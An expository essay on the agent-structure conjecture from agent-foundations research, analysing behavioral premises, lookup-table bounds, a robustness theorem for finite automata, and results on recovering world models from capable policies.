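# Adaptive and fixed-policy competence as premises for inferring agent structure

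## The agent-structure conjecture and two kinds of competence

The agent-structure conjecture is the claim that a system which reliably achieves goals probably has agent-like internals: a model of the world, a way of planning with that model, and a representation of what the system values. It comes from agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research that studies what agents are in general. *Agent structure problem*, a short account by Dovetail, a research group working on the conjecture, calls it a "pre-formal conjecture". Researchers have not yet defined "agent-like behavior" and "agent-like structure" mathematically.

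Developers train machine-learning systems to some level of performance, which is usually easier to measure than internal organization. If the conjecture is mostly true, good performance puts a lower bound on how agentic a system is. If it is false, some systems do well across a wide range of environments without being agents. Dovetail would also find that useful to know, since such systems would be less dangerous and society could build them with more confidence.

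A proof of the conjecture would be a *selection theorem*, a result that infers something about a system's internals from the performance it was selected for. Every selection theorem needs a behavioral premise, which states what the system must be able to do. The premise may require only that the system perform well in a known environment, or it may require that the system perform well without initially knowing which environment it is in. It is not obvious that the second, harder requirement supports a stronger conclusion about the system's internals.

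### From Garrabrant's question to Altair's hypothesis

Scott Garrabrant asked in a short 2019 post whether agent-like behavior implies agent-like architecture. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (Wentworth, 2022) made the question more specific, starting from a statement that Thomas Kwa had published with a $5,000 bounty. The premise is that a system steers far-away parts of the world into a relatively small region of their possible states. The desired conclusion is that the system very probably contains a world model and a search process, with the probability approaching 1 as the model's size or its optimization power grows.

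Wentworth means these as actual parts. He uses "search process" for a part that takes in any goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that scores well on it. It need not enumerate actions one by one. A world model takes in observations and answers the search process's queries. Each part interacts with the rest of the system only through that narrow interface. He does not count a proof that a system merely acts as if it had such parts, so he rules out both the standard coherence theorems and the Good Regulator theorem. The coherence theorems show that a consistent chooser behaves like a maximizer of expected utility. The Good Regulator theorem is a control-theory result that people often summarize as "every good controller is a model of what it controls".

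He is strict because different mechanisms can produce the same behavior. *Behavior versus structure* notes that quicksort and bubblesort turn the same input into the same sorted list by quite different steps, and that every computable function can be implemented by infinitely many algorithms. Inferring structure from behavior therefore requires an additional assumption, such as a limit on the system's size or speed.

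Alex Flint argued this point further in a comment under Wentworth's post, comparing two systems. The first fits a world model and then plans with it, both by gradient descent (repeated small steps in whatever direction improves a score). The second starts with some plan. In each round it samples a batch of world models, scores each one on the modelling objective, and adjusts the plan slightly for each model, in proportion to that model's score. In the limit it should arrive at the same plan as the first system, but it never stores a current best model or a distribution over models. It generally needs more computation, and Flint thought the interesting result to prove would be that the most efficient version has to keep modelling and planning separate.

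After publication, Wentworth also corrected the premise to say that the system must steer *robustly*. An exchange in the comments on his post illustrates why. One commenter imagined a computer programmed to wait 24 hours and then use a newly discovered flaw in Linux to take over machines across the internet. It steers a fair amount of the world but has neither a model nor a planner. Another commenter replied that it steers only until someone patches the flaw, whereas a system that could model and plan might discover other flaws. This reply changes the premise from doing well to doing well when circumstances differ from what the designer assumed.

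Alex Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, puts the same idea into the conclusion of the conjecture. His working hypothesis is that agent structure has three parts. The world model works very roughly like Bayesian inference, starting with little information about which world it is in and updating as observations arrive. The planning module identifies candidate actions and uses the world model to predict their outcomes. The representation of values selects the preferred outcome, and the system takes the corresponding action. To prove that policies must have this structure, Altair proposes running every policy in every environment of some class, discarding those that score below a threshold (the behavioral premise) or are too long, and asking how much agent structure the remaining policies must have.

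Altair's agent is thus a learner by definition, so a premise that a system can satisfy without learning is weak support for inferring a component that learns. He gives the example of mazes without loops, where following the rule "stay against the left wall" always leads to the end. The rule works however many different mazes the class contains, and a system following it never needs to identify which maze it is in.

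### What a policy is, and a puzzle about learners

A *history* is the sequence of actions and observations so far. A *policy* is a function from the history (and a goal, if one is given) to the next action, or to probabilities over next actions. An *environment* returns an observation for each action, and the *environment class* is the set of environments in which the policy has to do well. *Memory* is the internal state through which past experience influences the next action. Formally, a policy takes the whole history as input, but a physical machine has to store whatever part of the history it uses.

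*Regret* measures how far a policy falls short of the best policy that knows the environment. If V(π, e) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment e over some fixed number of steps, then

Reg(π, e) = [highest V attainable in e] − V(π, e).

A learner nearly always has some regret, because it makes mistakes before it has the evidence to avoid them. One can instead judge it against a prior, which assigns a probability w(e) to each environment before the interaction starts. A policy is *Bayes-optimal* if it maximizes Σ w(e) V(π, e), the expected reward averaged over the prior. This average includes the reward lost while learning, so a Bayes-optimal policy gives up reward for information only when the information raises expected later reward by at least as much.

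Once a programmer has chosen a learning algorithm and its starting values, the history alone determines its next action, or the probabilities of its possible actions. The algorithm is therefore an unchanging function of the history, even though it seems like the opposite of a fixed policy. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, define an agent as such a function and see "no real distinction between an agent and a policy". So "fixed policy" cannot mean "a function that stays the same", because every learning algorithm would then be a fixed policy.

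### Three contrasts

Policies differ in whether they use history, but using history is not the same as finding out which environment one is in. A blackjack player who counts cards already knows the rules and the make-up of the deck, and uses the cards already played to infer the current state of the game.

Another difference is whether a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, keep changing during operation or are frozen. A network with frozen weights can still improve during operation through its inputs and activations, which is called *in-context adaptation*, although people often describe such a network as having stopped learning. A network that keeps updating its weights is still one unchanging function of history under Abel and colleagues' definition, with the weights serving as memory. The difference is where the memory is stored, and two systems that differ in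 this way can still behave identically.

The remaining difference is whether a policy has to infer which environment it is in or receives that information as an input, called a *domain index*. Other theorems use a single environment, so the policy has nothing to identify. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, ask how much information about the environment one could extract from a policy that is already optimal for a particular goal. They note that their result makes no claim about the form of any internal model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, show that a predictive model of the environment can be recovered from a sufficiently capable policy that takes varied multi-step goals as input. Neither premise requires the policy to discover its environment while it operates.

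This last contrast matters most for the conjecture because it changes which functions satisfy the premise. Suppose two environments call for different actions. A policy with a domain index can look up the right response, but a policy without one has only its history to go on. If the policy without an index does well in both environments, its actions must depend on its history, and its memory must differ according to which environment produced that history. This follows directly from the premise, whether or not the weights change.

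The line between the two kinds of competence is not perfectly sharp, because a class of environments can always be redescribed as one larger environment with a hidden first move that picks a member of the class. An "unknown environment" then becomes a "known environment, unknown state", and the card counter and the learner look more alike. Under either description, something relevant to the best action is hidden at the start and experience reveals it.

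With that in hand, the two premises differ in the order of their quantifiers. For a class E and a tolerated regret ε:

- *Fixed-policy competence*: for every e in E there is a policy π, which may depend on e, such that Reg(π, e) ≤ ε. A single policy that reads a domain index amounts to the same thing, and the simplest case has only one environment in E.
- *Adaptive competence*: there is a single policy π, with no domain index, such that Reg(π, e) ≤ ε for every e in E, where the environments in E conflict enough that meeting the bound everywhere requires finding out which one is present.

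For any ε above zero, some policy always meets the first condition, because a best attainable reward exists. The content of a theorem is therefore what can be concluded about that policy. The second condition can fail, since there may be no time to learn. Its last clause excludes the wall-follower, a single policy that succeeds in every maze without adapting to any of them.

### Two arms and a thousand pulls

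For example, suppose a gambling machine has two arms. One pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.3. The policy gets 1,000 pulls, and the class contains two environments, one where the left arm is better and one where the right arm is better.

Always pulling the left arm earns 700 on average if the left arm is good and 300 if it is bad. No policy does better in the first environment. This perfect score is no evidence about a system's internal structure, since a brick resting on the left lever would earn it too. If a domain index identifies the environment, a rule with two entries earns 700 on average in both.

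Without the index, any policy that ignores its payouts pulls the left arm the same expected number of times, n, in both environments. Its expected earnings are 0.7n + 0.3(1,000 − n) in one and 0.3n + 0.7(1,000 − n) in the other. These add up to 1,000 for every n, so the policy averages 500 across the two environments. A policy that averages more than 500 must therefore be using the payouts it has received, which requires memory.

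A crude learner does far better than 500. It pulls each arm 20 times and then stays with whichever gave a reward more often, going left on a tie. The trial period yields 8 fewer points on average than pulling the good arm throughout. The learner then settles on the wrong arm less than once in a hundred runs, which lowers its average by another point or two, so it earns about 690 in either environment.

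A rule that keeps a running tally does better still. It adds 1 when the left arm pays or the right arm doesn't, subtracts 1 otherwise, and pulls left as long as the tally is zero or more. It earns about 699 on average when the left arm is good and about 698 when the right arm is. The rule is Bayes-optimal under a prior that gives each environment probability one half. A payout on the left and a missing payout on the right are equally strong evidence that the left arm is good, so both arms are equally informative and there is never a reason to sacrifice reward for information.

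The tally rule stores only one integer. This integer represents beliefs of a sort, since each step up multiplies the odds that the left arm is good by 7/3, and one might call it a very small world model. But the rule compares no candidate actions and predicts no outcomes, so nothing in it counts as planning. A table with one entry for each possible history would earn exactly as much reward, and *Robust finite policies are nontrivially structured* points out more generally that finite tables can come arbitrarily close to the optimum in any finite environment.

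### When a learner stops

The crude learner and the tally rule both adapt, but the crude learner stops responding to evidence after 40 pulls, while the tally rule never stops. Abel and colleagues define terms that make this difference precise. A *basis* is any non-empty set of base behaviors, each of which is itself an agent in their sense. A *learning rule* selects one base behavior for each history. The basis *generates* an agent if some learning rule, by switching among the base behaviors, reproduces what the agent does on every history that can occur. They prove that every agent has infinitely many bases that generate it without containing it, so one can describe any agent as if it were searching through a set of base behaviors.

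An agent *reaches* the basis if, after at least one possible history, it acts like a single base behavior forever. A *continual learning agent*, relative to a basis, is one that the basis generates and that never reaches it.

Suppose the basis consists of "always left" and "always right", and the pulls go on forever. The crude learner reaches this basis at pull 41. The tally rule never does, because a long enough run of bad luck remains possible and would flip its choice. This result is a little odd, since the tally drifts away from zero and, with probability 1, the rule eventually stops switching. Abel and colleagues list variants of their definition, including one based on whether an agent reaches the basis with probability 1. Under that variant, the tally rule reaches the basis too.

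The choice of basis matters even more than the choice of variant. If the basis includes the tally rule itself, the rule has already reached the basis before the first pull. The paper gives two replies to the worry that this makes the definition vacuous. First, it conjectures that any definition of continual learning will rest on some arbitrary reference object. Second, it argues that engineering constrains the choice in practice, because a network architecture supplies a basis in which every setting of the weights is a base behavior, with gradient descent as the learning rule. The second reply is more convincing, and it also explains why the question of frozen weights causes so much confusion. A frozen network that kept a tally in its activations would have stopped learning relative to the basis of weight settings, but it would still be a continual learner relative to the basis of "always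 left" and "always right".

In some environments, an agent that stops learning does earn less. One of the paper's examples has 10 Markov decision processes, each with its own rules for how states and actions lead to new states and rewards. At every step the active process changes with probability 0.001, and the agent's observations do not identify the active one. The experiment compared two versions of Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of future reward for each action in each state and corrects it after every step. One version used corrections of constant size, and the other gradually shrank them to zero. Averaged over 250 runs, the version that kept correcting earned more, as expected when the best actions keep changing. The two-armed machine never changes after the first pull, so a policy there can learn once, stop, and lose only about ten points in seven hundred.

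## Fixed policies, lookup tables and growing environments

The least demanding behavioral premise requires only good results. Many things that are clearly not agents satisfy it, and the comments under *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* contain several examples. Alex Flint asked there whether a single system that steers far-away parts of the world without a world model or any planning would disprove the conjecture. Wentworth replied that it could in principle, but that he wouldn't be surprised to look at such a counterexample and decide that the problem statement was missing something. His post also requires more of a disproof than of a proof, because a proof can use any mathematical framework that plausibly applies to the real world, while a disproof has to rule out all such frameworks.

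### Bombs, pathogens and a robot factory

Flint then brainstormed four examples, none of which he thought really refuted the conjecture. The first was a nuclear bomb, which very reliably pushes many distant objects into a high-entropy (disordered) configuration. The second was a pathogen let loose in a large population, which pushes people toward coughing. The third was the computer programmed to exploit a flaw in Linux, and the fourth was an animal species that spreads from its original home and changes the places it colonizes.

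The bomb is the weakest of these. Eigil Rischel pointed out that "high entropy" means a large part of the space of possible states, whereas the conjecture is about steering into a small part. Adam Jermyn suggested excluding bombs by requiring that a system's actions be specific to the starting situation, since a bomb succeeds by brute force and does the same thing wherever it is.

Jermyn replied that the exploit works only until someone patches the flaw. The same reply applies to the pathogen, because immune systems adapt, people invent vaccines, and a pathogen that doesn't evolve can't respond. So neither system steers *robustly*. Thane Ruthenis, whose comment led Wentworth to add "robustly" to the premise, illustrated how demanding it could be with a thermostat that keeps a room at the right temperature even while a hostile human civilization tries to cool it. He also noted that a target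 shielded from most of the world requires much less, since simple heuristics can cancel out the few disturbances that get through.

A pathogen that evolves can respond to countermeasures, and so can a spreading species. Jermyn found this case the most confusing. Natural selection has a sort of world model, in DNA that fits the organisms' surroundings, and a very short-sighted kind of planning, but he suspected these might be the wrong concepts for it.

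Flint simplified the case with an imaginary robot factory. Each day a central computer sends out simple robots that neither model nor plan, and the next day it deploys more of the robots that collected the most of some resource. The system as a whole improves, but any world model or planning in it is spread across the computer, the robots and their surroundings. In Flint's faster version, the computer trains a predictor on video from the robots and searches for robot policies that it predicts will do well. This version has a clear world model and planner, but they were added only to speed up what the factory already did.

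The slow factory is a better counterexample than the bomb, the pathogen or the exploit, because the word "robustly" doesn't exclude it. If the resource moves, later robots will follow it, given enough days. To exclude the factory, a premise would have to limit time or resources as well as require robustness.

Rischel tried another response to the exploit, based on the conjecture's claim that success makes agent-like internals very *probable*. Almost no starting state of a computer includes an unpublished exploit and a script that deploys it, so the likely explanation is a programmer, who does have a world model. Flint answered that almost no arrangement of atoms includes such a programmer either, and that an exploit is much simpler than a human. This seems right, so anyone stating a probabilistic version of the conjecture has to specify where its probabilities come from.

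### Filtering by performance, time and length

Jermyn's requirement that actions fit the situation doesn't exclude a long list of situations with an action written next to each one. Altair's procedure of running every policy in every environment and discarding the failures has to deal with such lists directly. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, each policy π gets a performance score after t time steps across the whole environment class, and it also has a description length. Let δ be the tolerated shortfall from ideal performance, n the maximum length, and struct(π) the degree of agent structure, from 0 for none to 1 for an ideal agent. Altair would like to find a function ε such that every surviving policy satisfies

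struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n),

with ε approaching zero as t grows and δ shrinks. (The post has δ going to infinity, presumably a slip, since δ measures a shortfall.) This is a template for a theorem. Altair has not defined struct, and setting ε = 1 makes the inequality true of every policy.

Running the policies for longer should let agents outperform heuristics. The limit on policy length is meant to exclude lookup tables. A table with one row per observation sequence gets the same score as the deterministic policy it copies, so no performance filter can separate the two. But if each observation is a single bit, the table needs over a billion rows for a run of 30 steps, and each further step doubles that number. Any fixed length limit therefore excludes the full table once t is large enough, though a limit that is too tight would also exclude the agents.

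*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) derives a minimum size for a lookup table. Suppose a black box has answered m different inputs correctly. If its program is a lookup table, it must store those m inputs and their m outputs, or compressed codes for them. Under the best code, an entry that occurs c times among these 2m takes log₂(2m/c) bits, so frequent entries get shorter codes. The minimum size of the table is the sum over all entries, which is 2m log₂(2m) bits when no two are the same. In that case, a program of one million bits can't be a lookup table once it has answered about 31,400 inputs correctly. If the policy has only two actions, each used half the time, its outputs compress well and the figure rises to about 53,500.

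This bound excludes a table but doesn't establish that the program computes the intended function on untried inputs. It also depends on what counts as a table. A commenter pointed out that a program could scramble or shorten its input and then look up the transformed input in a table, so that it never stores the original inputs. The reply was that such a program already captures something nontrivial about the function, and that a bound ruling out tables at any point in a program would be limited by the number of distinct outputs. This limit is serious for a policy, which may have only a handful of actions, because a bound based on distinct outputs can't exclude a small table somewhere inside it.

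The wall-following maze solver is a program of this kind. It chooses each move from a 16-row table, based only on which of the four neighboring sides are open. In mazes without loops it performs perfectly, so it passes the performance filter, and it is short enough to pass the length filter easily. Making the filters stricter doesn't help, because the rule's performance is already perfect and a tighter length limit would remove more elaborate policies first. Altair instead proposes a more diverse environment class. In a maze with a loop, for example, the rule can fail by following the same stretch of wall forever.

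He also mentions letting the environment class grow as an alternative to the length limit. A given table has a fixed number of rows, so a larger class may require rows that the table lacks. Winter Cross, a mathematician working with Dovetail, proved a theorem based on this idea.

### Performance in growing environments

*Robust finite policies are nontrivially structured* starts from a sequence of environments E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on. Each is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and no rewards, and each contains all the states and transitions of the one before. The new states form a layer around the old environment, and no action leads from an old state to a new one.

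Each environment comes with a finite set of goals, which includes the goals of the smaller environments. A goal can be any condition on the trajectory, as long as the probability of satisfying it is well defined. The post calls a starting state together with a goal an *initial condition*. If Cₙ is the set of initial conditions in Eₙ, the performance of a policy there is

Perfₙ(π) = Σ P(success given π and c), summed over all c in Cₙ.

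Performance never falls as n grows, because the old initial conditions remain in the sum. One policy is more *robust* than another if its performance asymptotically dominates the other's. The comparison uses big-O notation, which ignores constant factors, so being twice as good in every environment doesn't make a policy more robust. The best possible policy succeeds everywhere, so its performance grows as fast as the number of initial conditions. At the other extreme, a policy's performance eventually stops growing.

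### Why a table is only as robust as its default

A lookup-table policy L stores actions for a finite set of inputs and returns a default action d for any other input. Each input contains the history so far and the initial condition, which stays the same throughout a run. Since the table is finite, it contains only a finite number k of initial conditions.

From any other initial condition, L never finds a matching row, so it behaves exactly like the policy "always d" for the whole run. From the k initial conditions that do appear, it succeeds with probability at most 1 each. Therefore, in every environment,

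Perfₙ(L) ≤ k + Perfₙ(always d).

The number k may be a trillion, but it doesn't change as n grows, so the table is no more robust than its own default action. (The one small exception in big-O terms is that a table with even one success counts as more robust than a default action that never succeeds, because a positive constant dominates zero.) A policy more robust than *every* default policy, whichever action the default repeats, therefore can't be a lookup table.

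### From a non-table to two cycles

The argument so far treats a policy only as a function from inputs to actions. To say something about the policy's internals, Cross assumes that a deterministic finite automaton implements it, meaning a machine with a finite number of internal states that reads a string one character at a time. The current state and the next character determine the new state, and the state the machine ends in determines the action. A fixed encoding maps each combination of history and initial condition to a different string.

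A lookup table becomes a tree in this setting. To store separate actions for 00, 01, 10 and 11, the machine branches from its starting state to one of two states on the first character, and from there to one of four on the second. Each string has its own end state, which can have any action. All longer strings lead to a default state, where the machine stays no matter what it reads. The tree makes no use of similarities between strings, such as both ending in 1. The post calls any automaton that behaves like a lookup-table policy an *atomic classifier*, even if its diagram isn't a tree.

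Now take a policy that is more robust than every default policy. The rest of the proof has three steps.

1. There are infinitely many possible inputs and only finitely many actions, so some action a must be the response to infinitely many inputs. If only finitely many inputs led to other actions, the policy would be a lookup table with default a. Since it isn't one, infinitely many inputs lead to other actions, and at least one of these, b, is also the response to infinitely many inputs.
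2. Consider only the strings that lead to a. There are infinitely many, so one of them must be longer than the number of states in the automaton. While reading it, the automaton must enter some state twice, which means that it goes around a cycle. It could go around the same cycle any number of times and still end with action a.
3. The same is true of b. The post concludes that the automaton contains at least two "classifying" cycles, and that they are distinct because they lead to different actions.

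The word "distinct" is ambiguous here. Suppose an automaton has two states, one with action a and the other with action b, and switches between them on every character. Infinitely many strings lead to each action, but the diagram contains only one loop. The post's illustrations include a loop through more than one state, so it apparently counts the circuit that ends at a separately from the circuit that ends at b. On this reading, an automaton's diagram must have either two different loops or one loop whose states have different actions.

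Suppose the automaton has only one loop and every state on it has action a. A path that left the loop would have to either come back, which creates a second loop, or enter another loop, so no path can leave. Every long enough string therefore ends on the loop and gets action a. Only finitely many strings end anywhere else, so the automaton is a lookup table.

Even an atomic classifier has one loop, at its default state. The theorem therefore adds one more loop, or a second action on the existing loop.

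### Square roots and halves

The premise that a policy be more robust than every default is less natural than it first appears. Suppose each new environment adds one keypad with a left and a right button, so that environment Eₙ contains n keypads. A keypad opens if the first two presses match its code. The policy has one task per keypad, which is to open it starting from no presses.

Suppose first that the code is left–right on every keypad except numbers 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, where it is left–left. Among the first n keypads, always pressing left opens about √n, and always pressing right opens none. A policy that presses left and then right opens the other n − √n or so. With 10,000 keypads, it opens 9,900, while always pressing left opens 100, and this ratio grows without limit as n increases. The policy therefore satisfies the premise, so by the theorem it isn't a lookup table. This also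 follows directly from its outputs, which are left for infinitely many inputs (every keypad before the first press) and right for infinitely many others (every keypad after it).

A policy can be robust in this sense without performing well. A policy that opens one keypad in every hundred is also more robust than always pressing left, because n/100 grows faster than √n. But it opens fewer keypads than always pressing left in any environment with fewer than 10,000 keypads, and it fails at 99 percent of its tasks however large the environment is.

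If the codes are instead left–left on odd-numbered keypads and left–right on even-numbered ones, always pressing left opens half of them. A perfect policy opens all n, but a factor of two is too small to count as more robust. So no policy is more robust than always pressing left, and the theorem doesn't apply even to perfect performance.

The same problem arises whenever some default action succeeds at a fixed share of the tasks, however small. For example, if a single choice among ten actions decides each task, then in every environment some default action succeeds at a tenth or more of the tasks, so no policy can satisfy the premise.

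The inequality behind the theorem supports a better premise than the one in the post. It implies that a lookup table can never beat its own default action by more than k successes. So a policy whose lead over every default grows without limit can't be a lookup table, whatever the ratio of its successes to the default's. In the odd-and-even example, the perfect policy leads by n/2 and a policy that opens 51 percent of the keypads leads by n/100, and both leads grow without limit. The new premise also needs no exception for defaults that never succeed. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so the difficulty with halves comes from defining robustness in big-O terms and doesn't affect the underlying argument.

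### No unknown dynamics

The left-then-right policy learns nothing while it operates. Someone who knew the codes chose its two presses in advance. The policy uses only whether it has already pressed a button, and ignores the keypad's number. In a world where the usual code was right–left, it would fail at nearly every keypad, and the premise doesn't require it to cope with that possibility.

Making the environment larger adds tasks without adding uncertainty about how the world works. The nested environments together form one infinite environment with fixed transition probabilities, and the policy receives its starting state and goal as input. This is still fixed-policy competence, even with infinitely many tasks. Cross notes that a slightly altered proof works for a sequence of disjoint environments, which have no states in common. The starting state then identifies the environment, so it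 acts as a domain index.

The policy has to handle cases that no finite list could cover. This is a kind of generalization, and it rules out a policy that memorizes finitely many answers. But a designer who knows what the cases have in common can write a rule that covers infinitely many of them, and the system that follows the rule doesn't have to discover anything.

### How little two cycles amount to

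One of the automata in *Robust finite policies are nontrivially structured* chooses one action if its input ends in 0 and another if it ends in 1. Two states are enough for this, and they contain all the loops that the theorem requires. No part of the automaton predicts outcomes, compares plans or represents a goal.

How much such a machine can achieve depends on the encoding, which only has to give different inputs different strings. Suppose the encoding also appended to each string a character indicating the best action. An automaton that acted on that last character would then be optimal in every environment. The encoding would do all the difficult computation, and the theorem's conclusion does not cover the encoding because it is outside the automaton.

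The wall-follower also satisfies the premise. Suppose the environments are ever larger mazes without loops, the goal is the exit, and the encoding of each position includes which neighboring sides are open. The wall-follower reaches the exit from every starting position. The defaults, which repeat a single move, succeed only from positions very near the exit or in a straight line with it, and these are a shrinking share of all positions. The wall-follower is therefore more robust than every default, and it isn't a lookup table. Replacing the length limit with a robustness requirement excludes the tables that Altair worried about, but it still admits the wall-follower, which he had used to show why the environment class must be diverse.

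The post describes the cycles as pointing only "vaguely in the direction of agent structure" and as a long way from what would make a policy an agent. Wentworth's conditions for a solution are stricter still. The Dovetail environments are Markov decision processes with no hidden state, and in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* he rejects in advance any solution that assumes such a framework, because it can't plausibly represent the everyday world.

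The proof also depends on the restriction to finite automata, because it uses the finite number of states to find cycles. The tally rule for the two-armed gambling machine falls outside this restriction if the pulls never end, because its tally can grow without limit. Finite memory also hurts learners' performance over long periods. A pushdown automaton, which adds an unlimited stack to a finite automaton, could store the tally, and Cross reports a similar result for pushdown policies.

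The post lists two directions for further work, extending the result to Turing machines and placing more assumptions on the environment. The second looks more promising for the agent-structure conjecture, because a more powerful machine can still run the left-then-right policy. As long as the tasks reward that policy, no theorem about robust performance can show that the machine contains a world model or a planner. Cross suggests that with well-chosen environments, a natural robustness criterion might require features that work like world models, search processes or representations of values.

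## Policies that are told the goal or the change in the environment

The left-then-right policy for keypads needs very little information about its environment, because nearly every task has the same solution. Richens and colleagues instead give a policy a wide variety of goals in a single environment, some of which require it to judge how likely a particular event is. Anyone who can query the policy can then infer the environment's dynamics from its choices.

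### Goals, depth and failure rate

The environment is a finite Markov decision process without rewards. The policy always observes the current state, the transition probabilities never change, and from any state some sequence of actions can lead to any other. For each state s, action a and next state s′, let p be the probability that taking a in s leads to s′. Richens and colleagues use "world model" to mean a set of estimates of all these probabilities with a bound on their error.

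The simplest goals are to reach a given state or take a given action now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal can also list several of these in a fixed order, and the length of the list is the goal's *depth*. A goal can also allow a choice between lists. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, the robot has to compare the chance that the repair goes wrong with the chance that it finds no engineer.

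The premise is that for every goal up to depth n, the policy's probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best attainable probability. The *failure rate* δ is a normalized, per-goal regret. If the best policy achieves some goal 60 percent of the time, a policy with δ = 0.5 must achieve it at least 30 percent of the time.

### Reading a probability from one choice

Suppose a robot lives in a building where pressing a certain button turns on a light with probability p. To find p, one gives the robot a goal with two options:

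- Step left first, then press the button 50 times, with the light coming on *at most* k times.
- Step right first, then press the button 50 times, with the light coming on *more than* k times.

The robot may take any amount of time to return to the button between presses. Only its first step, left or right, affects how often the light comes on.

If p = 0.5, the right-hand option is more likely to succeed for every k up to 24. At k = 25 the left-hand option becomes more likely, with a probability of 56 percent. The best policy therefore switches from right to left at k = 25, and dividing by the number of presses gives the estimate 25/50 = 0.5. In general, the switch occurs at the median number of successes, which is never more than one away from 50p. (The best policy still fails 44 percent of the time at k = 25, but the premise only compares a policy with the best attainable.)

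A policy with a failure rate above zero may switch too early or too late. With δ = 0.5, it can choose the worse option if that option is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. In this example, it could switch anywhere from k = 23 to k = 27, which gives an estimate between 0.46 and 0.54.

Each press adds two sub-goals, getting to the button to press it and then seeing the required result. Together with the first step, 50 presses make a goal of depth 101. For goals of depth n, the theorem bounds the error of the estimate p̂ by

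|p̂ − p| ≤ √[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

With p = 0.5 and n = 101, the bound is about 0.07 for a policy with no failures and 0.10 for one with a failure rate of 0.5. These figures are larger than the errors in the example because the proof uses the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which holds for any distribution with the same mean and variance.

The bound goes to zero as n grows, for any failure rate below 1. At δ = 0.9, where the policy may do only a tenth as well as the best one, the bound is 0.22 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 10,001. It shrinks because over thousands of presses, the share of successes is almost certain to be close to p. Unless k is close to the expected number of successes, one of the two options is therefore almost certain to fail, and a policy that chose it would do far less than a tenth as well as the best one.

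Rare events are easier to miss. If p = 0.001, the light has a 95 percent chance of never coming on in 50 presses. The best policy steps left even at k = 0, as it would if the light were broken, so the estimate is zero. A policy needs to distinguish rare events from impossible ones only when its goals are deep enough for the difference to matter.

### No opportunity to experiment

The recovery procedure uses only the policy's first action, which the policy chooses before it has pressed the button. The policy must therefore contain the information about p from the start.

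For example, suppose p is 0.3 in one building and 0.7 in another, and the robot isn't told which building it is in. At k = 25, the left-hand option succeeds more than 99 percent of the time in the first building and less than 1 percent of the time in the second. A deterministic policy takes the same first step in both, so it fails more than 99 percent of the time in one of them. It can't press the button a few times before choosing, because its first step commits it to an option.

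So the premise allows policies that never learn, and it also excludes any policy that would have to discover the dynamics during operation. As a result, Richens and colleagues note, no policy can guarantee good performance on long tasks in domains where nobody can feasibly learn the dynamics in advance, and some learning during operation will be necessary.

### Goals judged by the next step

The bound is useless at depth 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could do better for *myopic* goals, which depend only on the state immediately after the first action. Their proof considers an environment in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is then optimal for any myopic goal, so an optimal policy is consistent with any value of the transition probability p from 0 to 1.

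If the actions do have different effects, an optimal policy that chooses one button over another to turn on a light shows that the first is at least as likely to work. But both might work nearly always or hardly ever. The left-or-right goals avoid this problem because both options concern the same button, so the choice depends on how p compares with a known fraction, k out of 50, instead of with another unknown probability.

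### An experiment with built-in models

To test the method, Richens and colleagues randomly generated an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most 5 possible outcomes in each state. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random action, then planned with those estimates. The recovery procedure had no access to the estimates and could only query the policy. It used simpler goals than the theorem does, offering a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures.

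Deeper goals reduced the mean error in the recovered probabilities much more when the agents had more experience. When the maximum depth rose from 10 to 200, the error fell from 0.066 to 0.031 for agents with 10,000 steps of experience, but only from 0.171 to 0.155 for those with 500. For the more experienced agents, it stayed at 0.031 at greater depths. (Each figure is an average over ten agents.) This pattern would be expected if most of the remaining error came from the agents' own estimates, which more questioning cannot improve.

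All the agents failed completely on some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The recovered models were still fairly accurate when the average failure rate was low. This makes the result more relevant to real systems, which are unlikely to have a uniform failure rate over millions of goals. But the agents started with explicit models, so the experiment shows that one can recover a model from an agent's behavior when the agent has one. It doesn't test whether a system built without a model acquires one.

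### Random choices and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assume a deterministic policy that always observes the current state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both assumptions.

If a policy chooses at random, its failure rate has to be below 1/2 for its choices to reveal anything about p. The two options are mutually exclusive and cover every possible result, so a policy that tosses a coin succeeds half the time for every k. It always does at least half as well as the best policy, but its choices reveal nothing about p. In the example with two buildings, a coin toss is also the robot's best protection against being in the wrong one. When the failure rate is below 1/2, the policy has to favor the better option whenever the difference between the two is large, and the error still shrinks as 1/√n, though with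 larger constants.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. With 50 presses, "at most k" and "more than k" together cover 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) sequences of results. Each of his goals gives the policy a choice of only two sequences, such as "one success" and "four failures in a row". If p = 0.3, the best policy chooses one success (probability 0.30) over four failures (0.24), but three failures (0.34) over one success. These two choices show that p is between about 0.28 and 0.32. For deterministic policies with a failure rate below 1/2, the error shrinks as log n / n, which is faster than 1/√n.

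The extension to hidden states is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose the robot can't see anything. Since there is no deadline, it can wander at random until it has pressed the button 50 times. Its first step is still the only real decision, and choosing that step well still requires information about p. Cifuentes acknowledges that the policy can achieve such a goal without detecting that it has, and that a time penalty might make the theorem false. The goals also refer to the true states of the environment. If they referred to observations and every state looked the same, an optimal policy wouldn't need to reflect the transition probabilities.

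### A policy that receives a description of the change

In all these results the environment stays the same and the goal varies. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, instead keep the goal fixed and vary the environment, and the policy receives each change as an input called a domain index.

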